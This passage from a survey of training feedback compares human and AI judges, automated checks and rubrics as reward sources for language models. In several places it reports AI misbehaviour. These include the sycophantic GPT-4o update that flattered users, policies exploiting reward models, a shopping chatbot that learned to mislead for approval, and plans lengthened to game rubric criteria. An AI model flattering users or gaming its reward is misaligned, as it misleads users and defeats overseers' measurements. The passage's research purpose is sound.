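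*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, by 10% overall. The improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. By contrast, the study by Jain and colleagues found that showing judges two opposing AI analyses neither helped nor hurt them.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to outperform, and people usually consult models that are right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was right on about 75% of the questions and told participants that it was right most of the time. The 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI, less than the roughly 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave.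 Reading arguments for both sides first made no significant difference overall, although it helped on the questions the AI had got wrong.

In a second study, 106 freelancers earned $17.50 per question and spent about 20 minutes checking the AI's answer online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to research. Their judgements were 73% accurate with the list and 74% without it, which was no more accurate than the AI's answers. Checking online also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even wrong ones.

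### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to check one step of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each difficult question into about nine subtasks. The model answered the subtasks where its confidence was high, passed about a fifth of all subtasks to people, and combined the results.

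| Type of question | Change from unaided human accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | +25 |
| Expert-level exam questions | +18 |
| Searching for facts | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

These changes come from 122 questions across eight datasets, so each rests on only a handful of items. The failure on deception has a clear cause, however. When given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something while talking about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody checked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

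Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues found that on tedious questions, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves.

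In *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), people were good at answering single questions and combining the answers, but they missed steps when they broke a question down themselves, and often didn't notice that it had several steps. It would be sensible to have the model propose the parts and a person check that they fully cover the original question.

### Learning from behaviour nobody labelled

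A simulated robot produces far more behaviour than people will judge. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses each human label to improve what the robot learns from all of it. The robot stores every step it takes, together with a reward, and trains on the stored steps repeatedly. When new labels change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards, so a label collected late in training also corrects what the robot learns from its earliest attempts.

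SURF, which followed in 2022, adds labels automatically. When the reward model is nearly certain which of two clips a person would prefer, SURF treats the prediction as a human label, a technique called pseudo-labelling. If the model must be 99% certain, the two clips' predicted rewards must differ by at least 4.6. SURF also trims clips that people have judged and keeps the original label, on the assumption that a slightly shorter clip wouldn't change the person's preference. Pseudo-labels help the reward model apply what it has learned more consistently, but they add no new information about what people want, and they reinforce any mistake the model is confident about.

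In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) use bad behaviour because it is easy to produce. They record 50,000 steps of a robot acting at random, give every step the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on this data before collecting any human feedback. The robot then practises briefly so that the first human comparisons cover behaviour that wasn't in this data.

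The team added this step to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and tested them on nine tasks with a simulated judge. With the same number of labels, the step significantly improved the final result or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. In a related test, a robot trained with as few as 60 simulated ratings matched the final performance of one trained on the true reward.

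Sixteen people then trained robots on two balancing tasks with 40 or 48 comparisons per run, and the method beat PEBBLE on both. Such tests are uncommon. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had used human judges other than the authors.

The method relies on random behaviour being close to the worst possible. That assumption is reasonable for a robot learning to walk, but not for a chatbot, because a persuasive false answer can do more harm than random text.

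### Pretraining a reward model

Text that people or models have already written is a cheap source of data for language models. In the WorldPM experiments, for example, forum votes reduced the need for other labels.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a method that starts training a reward model without human votes. The developer collects responses to the same prompts from many language models. Given one response as a reference, the reward model learns to score another response from the same model above one from a different model. Nobody has to label the responses, because the developer knows which model wrote each one. The developer then trains the reward model on a smaller set of human rankings, so that it learns which differences matter to people.

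A 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the preferred answer in 81.0% of comparisons on science and technical subjects, against 54.8% for earlier leading reward models. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't use, so some of the improvement may come from the reference rather than the pretraining. Somebody also has to supply a good reference for every prompt, which offsets some of the effort saved.

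### Clicks, edits and accepted suggestions

Once a system is in use, its users supply feedback in the course of using it. Chatbots offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another, but Lambert's textbook mentions an algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that can train directly on such labels. A user's edit to an answer is more informative, because the original and edited versions form a preference pair and the difference between them shows where the fault was.

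Accepted suggestions can serve as a reward too. Suppose a coding assistant earns 1 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.5 when the programmer rejects it, and earns nothing by staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, making a suggestion pays only when

p − 0.5 × (1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above one third. The assistant learns when to keep quiet as well as what to suggest. But programmers often accept code before they have run it, so this signal has the same weakness as the immediate ratings in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues.

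Most users never click a rating button, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 90% of users and a flattering one satisfies 70%. Suppose also that 1% of users click a rating, except that the users who liked the flattering answer were so pleased that 5% of them click. The plain answer then gets 90% thumbs-up and the flattering one gets 92%, and collecting more clicks wouldn't correct the ranking.

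### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

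A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward model scores an agreeable answer 0.05 below a frank one, while a model of users' clicks scores it 0.3 higher. Overall, the agreeable answer scores 0.02 lower if the click model has a weight of 0.1, but 0.04 higher if the weight is 0.3. With a KL penalty of 0.05, a policy that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training would agree 14% of the time after training with the lower weight and 36% with the higher one.

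The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured approval from the same kind of people whose approval had helped train the model.

OpenAI had made several changes at once and didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the clicks, so the episode is better evidence of the direction of the error in users' feedback than of its size. The company still regarded a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong. Developers could use those clicks to choose which answers to send to paid judges, and base the reward only on the judges' decisions.

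## When can AI judges stand in for people?

A language model can do the work of paid human judges, producing preference labels or scores for less than a cent each. Unlike them, it doesn't get tired, and a developer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. But its errors tend to be in the same direction, so whether it can replace people depends on how large they are and how many human labels the developer could afford instead.

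### How an AI judge produces a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical judging procedure for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which the researchers tested at Google. The judge, a language model, receives instructions on what makes a good answer, sometimes a few worked examples, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. Language models give every possible next word a probability, so the developer reads off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 100%. If they come to 60% and 40%, the label is 0.6, and the developer trains the reward model on a 60% preference for response 1 instead of a firm choice.

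Lee and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing, which usually brings its choices closer to people's. They also showed it every pair twice, the second time in reverse order, and averaged the two results to get the label.

The judge can also replace the reward model. For each new response, it gives a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the probability-weighted average becomes the reward. A response equally likely to get a 7 or an 8 scores 7.5, or 0.44 after a linear rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. Direct scoring avoids training a reward model on answers that the policy soon stops giving. In the study, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from training with a reward model built on the same judge's labels. However, every training episode needs a call to the judge. At a cent per call, a run of a million episodes would cost $10,000.

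### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the method widely known. The team at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm, so they instead wrote a "constitution" with 16 principles for each of two training stages. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

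In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, doing this four times per prompt. For example, when asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it first named an app, then revised its answer to explain that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. A new model was then trained on the rewritten answers.

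That model then wrote pairs of responses, and another model chose the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels.

Crowdworkers found the assistant trained partly on AI labels more harmless, and only slightly less helpful, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favored the AI labels. Earlier crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies, so the assistant trained on their labels learned to avoid sensitive questions. For the final test, the team told crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. The AI labels followed these new instructions, but the human labels had been collected under the old ones. Still, AI feedback made the target easier to change, because the team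 only had to rewrite a few principles instead of collecting the labels again.

Too much training on the AI labels produced harsh replies and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Judges that reasoned before choosing were overconfident, and keeping their label probabilities between 40% and 60% gave better results.

### How close AI labels came to human ones

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels used for the same purpose under the same instructions, which *Constitutional AI* didn't do. They tested three tasks, using a large model from Google's PaLM 2 family as the judge and a much smaller one as the policy. People, rather than the AI judge, evaluated the results.

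| Result | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows aren't statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness.

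The policies trained with AI labels and human labels performed equally well, even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness). Some of the extra accuracy of the reward models trained on human labels may have come from learning habits of those particular labellers that don't make an answer better. In another test, two reward models were trained on AI labels produced with different instructions, and the less accurate one (74.2% against 77.9%) led to better summaries.

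The largest AI judge matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the higher figure with the 73% to 77% agreement between people, but they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, so the AI judge would probably score lower on a full mix of pairs.

They put the price of an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67, about 11 times as much. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives 2026 prices of less than $0.01 for an AI label and $1 or more for a human one, which makes the human label at least 100 times as expensive.

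AI judges have also improved. On JudgeBench, a model has to pick the right answer from a pair on difficult questions, so guessing scores 50%. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported 59.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86.2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. Both models are now old. Lambert thinks most developers no longer need to train their own judge, because laboratories train their leading models extensively for judging. The exception is work that depends on private information.

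### Noise against bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The measured errors support part of this.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of whether it comes first or second. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, their largest judge chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so on 56%. Averaging the two orders makes such a pair nearly a tie. Its label then carries little information but doesn't push the reward in any direction, so the bias acts like noise. AI labels therefore have little noise only when the judge is a strong model.

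Length bias affects people too, and in the same study, human labels were no better protected against it than AI labels on the summarization task. Summaries averaged 164 characters after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels, up from 132 for the starting policy. Adjusting for length reduced the trained policies' win rates over the starting policy to 59% and 61%, respectively.

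Style can mislead a reward model far more. Liu and colleagues report results on a test that pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies their style. A reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the right answer 92.1% of the time when the style favoured it, but 54.0% of the time when the wrong answer was longer and better formatted. AI models labelled much of the public data used to train such reward models, though this test doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from those labels.

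AI judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, a bias with no obvious human counterpart. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists this self-preference as a known fault, alongside length and position bias. It does most damage when one family of models writes the answers, labels them and grades the final policy, because the error then doesn't show up in the grades.

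Human labels have biases too, as the evasive assistant showed. The clearer difference is that dozens of people usually label a human dataset, so their individual tastes partly cancel out. When one model supplies every label, nothing offsets its quirks.

### Why a biased judge wins on a small budget

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer short answers, and the true figure is near 50%. Human labels cost $1.30 each and have no bias. AI labels cost one cent each but overstate the share by five percentage points. The typical error is √(0.25/n) for n human labels and √(0.05² + 0.25/m) for m AI labels. The 0.05² term comes from the bias, which collecting more AI labels doesn't reduce.

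| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 15.8 points | 1,300 | 5.2 points |
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 points | 13,000 | 5.0 points |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 130,000 | 5.0 points |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1,300,000 | 5.0 points |

The AI judge is the better purchase for budgets up to about $130. The break-even point is roughly 0.25/b² human labels, where b is the judge's bias, so a judge with a bias of one percentage point would be the better purchase until the developer could afford 2,500 human labels. A reward model also has to learn many preferences. If it had to learn 100 unrelated ones, each needing its own labels, a five-point bias in each would raise the break-even point from 100 human labels to 10,000. This helps to explain why small academic projects find AI labels adequate while large laboratories keep buying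 human ones.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Combining human and AI labels doesn't remove the AI judge's bias. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries and did no better than with human labels alone. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to measure the judge's error. Suppose the judge picks the shorter answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People then label 500 pairs that the judge has also labelled. The judge picks the shorter answer in 61% of these pairs, and people pick it in 55%. The judge therefore picks the shorter answer six points too often, so the corrected figure for the whole set is 54%.

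The same subtraction works on the training loss. The developer calculates the loss from the AI labels, then subtracts the average difference between the AI-label loss and the human-label loss on pairs that have both labels. If a different policy wrote the human-labelled answers, the developer weights each of those pairs by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the other one. A pair whose two answers are each twice as likely under the current policy gets a weight of four.

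Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a limit on corrections that remove all the bias. With n human labels, the squared error can't fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation in human labels that the AI labels can't predict. For the short-answer question, with a near-even split, S is

0.25 × [1 − (2a − 1)²],

where a is the agreement rate between the judge and people. At 78% agreement S is 0.17, so even unlimited AI labels are worth only about 46% more human labels. At 90% agreement, they make each human label worth about 2.8.

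Frankel and colleagues therefore leave some of the bias in. Their method gives the AI labels more weight when the estimated bias B is small compared with the noise in the correction, and the best achievable squared error is

B² × (S/n) / (B² + S/n).

With a five-point bias and 100 human labels, either source alone has a typical error of 5.0 points. The full correction reduces it to 4.1 and the blend to 3.2. These figures apply when the developer knows B, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same few human labels.

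Their method did better than earlier corrections in tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset Lambert describes as synthetic, so the labels treated as correct probably came from another AI model. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method moves a judge towards people's preferences.

### RLTHF: sending people the likely mistakes

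A developer can also have people label the examples that the AI judge probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a reward model to find those examples.

1. An AI judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each one, the developer subtracts the score of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and ranks the pairs by this gap.
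3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, so it is probably right. A gap near zero or below suggests a hard pair or a mistake.
4. The ranked gaps form a curve with two sharp bends, which mark off the trustworthy labels at the top and the doubtful ones at the bottom. If the upper bend is at a gap of +3, the method reverses any label with a gap below −3 without asking anyone. People start labelling from that point.
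5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't swamp it, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The cycle then repeats.

The developer runs this on a random quarter of the data and uses the final reward model to label the rest.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on Anthropic's 161,000 chat comparisons and on 93,000 of the Reddit summary comparisons, with GPT-4o as the first judge. On the chat data, people labelled 6% of the pairs and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, they labelled 7% and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1.30 each, the chat labels would cost about $12,600, instead of $209,000 for labelling every pair. Labelling the same number of random pairs barely helped, and repeating the cycle without any human labels didn't help at all.

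However, the study used no new human labels, and it altered the old ones. The team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label the model disagreed with, which was 25% of the chat data and 20% of the summaries. The altered labels served both as the "human" answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy. A reward model can predict such labels much more easily than real ones. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on unaltered human labels from the same chat project reached only 72% to 76% accuracy. The alteration also required human labels for the whole dataset, which is the expense RLTHF is supposed to avoid.

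Xu and colleagues defend the change by showing that it improves the trained policy. The table gives how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI judge from another model family, preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
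| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The original human labels did little better than GPT-4o's, so much of the improvement came from removing inconsistent labels, whether people or GPT-4o had supplied them. The 6% to 7% figure is how many answers RLTHF needs when its judges are nearly consistent. Real people would see mainly hard pairs, on which they make more mistakes, and repeating each of their labels four times would amplify those mistakes.

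### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined people and AI

Liu and colleagues had people do fresh labelling for Skywork-Reward-V2, starting with a stage of eight rounds that covered about a million pairs of responses. An AI model first labelled every pair with the type of task, how subjective and controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. People then checked these labels and chose the better response under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but not simply accept an assistant's verdict.

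In each round, the system trained a reward model on AI labels and then had it predict the human ones. For each wrong prediction, the system looked for eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each right one it looked for fewer as the model's confidence rose (four at 60% confidence, one at 90%). Several AI judges read similar pairs that people had already labelled, then voted on a label for each new pair. A human label could therefore correct a mistake and also guide the judges on similar pairs.

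The second stage used no people. If the best reward model agreed with a pair's existing label from a public dataset, the label stayed. If not, the AI judges decided, again using human examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provided another test. The process kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

The team measured what each ingredient added in the first round, as an average score over several tests of reward models. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, while human checking brought the total gain to 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human decisions improved their filtering by 0.9 points. A separate experiment changed what the people had to work with:

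| What people used | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| The AI model's notes as well | 1.1 points |
| Notes, search, code execution and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and differences between the sets alone could account for up to 0.6 points, so unaided human labels made no clear difference. Human labels became useful once people could look things up and run code. The AI judges, as described, only read the responses and the examples. Giving them the same tools would show how much of the advantage came from the people rather than the tools.

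### Choosing who answers

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea without people. A reward model handles the ordinary cases, and the uncertain ones go to a stronger AI judge, which judges unfamiliar answers better but needs more computing. A developer could add people as a third level. According to Lambert, later studies with broad tests, including some reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending a set of challenging comparisons to people and leaving most of the data to AI.

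The best pairs to send to people are those where a person would be right much more often than the AI judge, and these aren't always the pairs where the judge is most uncertain. Suppose that across a whole dataset the judge errs on 22% of pairs and people err on 16%. Replacing 100 AI labels with human ones then costs $130 and corrects a net six errors, at about $22 each. On a group of pairs where the judge errs 45% of the time and people still err 16%, a correction costs $4.50. But if people err on 40% of that group, a correction costs $26, which is more than the $22 it would cost if the developer chose pairs at random. To learn how the difference in error rates varies, a routing system needs some pairs that both the judge and people have labelled and whose right answer is known.

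### Whether laboratories still need human labels

The case for replacing people rests mainly on direct comparisons. AI labels matched human ones on two of Lee and colleagues' tasks and beat them on the third, and the original human labels in the *RLTHF* experiments did little better than GPT-4o's. These comparisons cover short summaries and general chat, where a language model has all the information it needs to judge a response. They also used small policies. A larger policy can express finer differences, so it might show the effects of judge errors that don't appear in a small one.

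However, Lambert reports that leading laboratories regard human preference data as a major competitive advantage, and Nvidia has combined human labels with AI feedback in several published models. AI developers also pay companies such as Mercor large sums for human data, which suggests they expect it to help. It is unclear how much it helps, because the laboratories don't publish comparisons of the same large policy trained with and without human labels. Lambert says one reason to buy human data may be that it allows finer control over how a product behaves, but adds that nobody has studied this.

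His practical advice is to begin with AI feedback and expect to add people as the project grows, which fits the budget calculation above.

### When the AI judge lacks the same information

Replacing human judges with an AI judge doesn't supply missing evidence, but it makes it cheaper to collect enough labels to average out luck. The 270 labels needed in the two-plan example would cost $351 from people and $2.70 from an AI judge. The savings only help if the developer can also run the plans that many times.

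Cheaper labels don't remove the systematic errors caused by rare large losses, failures missing from a log or delayed consequences. For example, Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot became misleading because it was rewarded for the immediate approval of a "customer" that was a language model.

More reasoning helps only if the answer can be worked out from what the judge has. Liu and colleagues' figures for JudgeBench show this by subject:

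| Subject | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low reasoning effort | o3-mini, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.6% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 54.1% | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Programming | 59.5% | 83.3% | 100% |

Extra reasoning raised judging accuracy by 20 points on reasoning questions but by less than five on knowledge questions, where a judge can rarely deduce a fact it lacks.

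A judge that lacks the information to tell which answer is better should give each 50%, so that the reward model learns nothing from the comparison. If it gives one answer 90%, repeating the question won't expose the guess, because the same model will usually guess the same way. The correction methods will also miss the guess when people lack the information too, because these methods treat human labels as the truth. If a false log misleads both the judge and the labellers, the measured bias is zero. The developer has to give the judge new evidence, such as the complete log, a search result or the program's output.

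## Can written criteria or automatic checks replace labels?

When a program can check an answer, a developer can often use the test result as the reward instead of asking an AI judge. This is called a verifiable reward. Where no test exists, someone can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer needs, and have a model score answers against it. With both methods, people decide what counts as good before training instead of judging answers during it, and they can use the same test or rubric to grade any number of answers.

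### Training on known answers

OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek later published a full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and used no human examples of reasoning. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned 1 if its final result matched the known one, or if its program passed a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. A second reward covered only the layout.

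The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

signal = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The run produced about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), and nobody had to read them. Having crowdworkers judge them at $1.30 each would have cost about $6.9 million, and few crowdworkers could have judged competition mathematics. DeepSeek also chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning, because policies exploit such models in long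 runs.

Most of the human work had happened earlier, when people wrote exam questions and contest problems for other people. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites, which don't publish their tests, so it had a model write programs to generate them. Solutions that contestants had already submitted in effect supplied the labels. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known correct solution failed and kept those that caught known wrong ones.

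### What tasks and environments cost

Laboratories now also train agents on work that has no ready-made answer key. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. The suppliers sell tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, and environments where the agent works, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Coding remained a major source of demand, and demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports was growing quickly.

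Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software engineering tasks reaching $20,000. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

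A $1,000 task with an automatic grader costs as much as 100 expert judgements at $10 each, so it is cheaper once the policy has attempted the task more than 100 times. The task also keeps some of its value when the policy changes, because the grader can score the new policy's attempts too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that paying much less than $500 per task is a false economy, because a poor task wastes the compute used on it. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

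Much of the human labour goes into verifying the automatic checks. SWE-bench is a collection of real software bugs that a model has to fix so that a project's tests pass. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500, or about ten expert reviews per usable problem. *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), which explains why OpenAI stopped using the collection, reports a later audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them still had tests that rejected correct solutions.

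### One bit at the end of a long task

Like a preference label, a pass or a fail carries at most one bit, and often much less. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the result carries H(p) bits: 1 bit at 50%, 0.14 bits at 2%, and nothing at 0% or 100%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. At a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 attempts fail entirely, but only 8% of groups of 128 do. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

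The result also doesn't show which step caused it. If an agent takes 200 actions to fix a bug and 50 of them are pointless, training on the pass makes all 200 more likely. The effect on the pointless actions averages out only over many attempts, because those actions also appear in failed attempts.

This weak signal can still be useful when attempts are cheap. R1-Zero's answers could at first be up to 32,768 tokens long. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize quotes for Grok 4, an answer of that length costs $0.49. One bit then costs $0.49 at a 50% success rate and about $3.50 at 2%, compared with at least $10 from a $10 expert label. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of bit measure different things, and it leaves out the price of the task. But the developer can run thousands of attempts overnight without finding any annotators.

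The advantage shrinks when each attempt takes a long time to grade. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for that reason, and R1 was only slightly better at it than the company's previous model.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the method to questions that have no single checkable answer. They had a language model read a reference answer to each of about 20,000 medical questions and write a rubric for it, with 7.5 criteria on average. During training, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and

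reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table shows the rubric, with the weights used in the experiments, applied to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq, notes that such severe acidosis needs care, and then recommends the full amount. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

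| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
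| Doesn't overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A scores 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and answer B scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, so the safer answer, B, scores higher. But if the judge gives answer A credit for the half-met criterion, A's score rises to 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, and training favours the answer with the dangerous dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, though it makes the reward harder to inspect.

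### Gains, and the human effort behind them

In one experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians had written grading criteria. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's own score | 23.9% |
| AI judge comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
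| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model derived from a reference answer did about as well as rubrics the physicians wrote, so an expert may only need to supply one good answer per question for a model to turn into criteria. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using a rubric written for each one. But all of these rewards came from AI judges, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on preference labels.

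*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison for instruction following. For each of 130,000 instructions, a model read several responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. An AI judge scored responses on each item, and a short program checked items such as whether a text contains a given keyword. No person labelled anything for this. The table compares this method with training on two established reward models, using one test of strict formatting instructions and one of broader requirements.

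| Source of the reward | Formatting instructions (IFEval, strict) | Broader requirements (InFoBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Checklists | 72.6% | 84.1% |

Checklists beat the better reward model by 2.4 points on the first test and 0.6 on the second. They improved the policy on all five tests in the study, which neither reward model did. But the Skywork model beat them by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. Checklists seem to help most when the user has stated what they want.

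Once the criteria exist, scoring answers against them costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-checked criteria. The AI judge cost about $12 in total. The stated settings imply that it scored 12,800 answers, at about a tenth of a cent each. Expert work on the criteria would cost about $19,000 if it took half an hour per prompt at $95 an hour.

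### When the outcome comes too late

An automatic check works only if the outcome is known during training. Running a clinical trial to find out whether a treatment plan is good would take too long, and a single trial might succeed or fail by luck. A rubric can assess the plan before anyone carries it out, much as Knox and colleagues proposed asking people to judge decisions instead of results.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used written criteria to train a model to write research plans. A model read published papers and extracted from each one a research goal and ten features that a valid plan should have. A frozen copy of the starting policy then graded new plans. Its grades were useful because it saw the ten features and the policy in training did not. In early experiments, plans grew much longer because a longer plan covers more criteria by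 chance, so the team limited their length.

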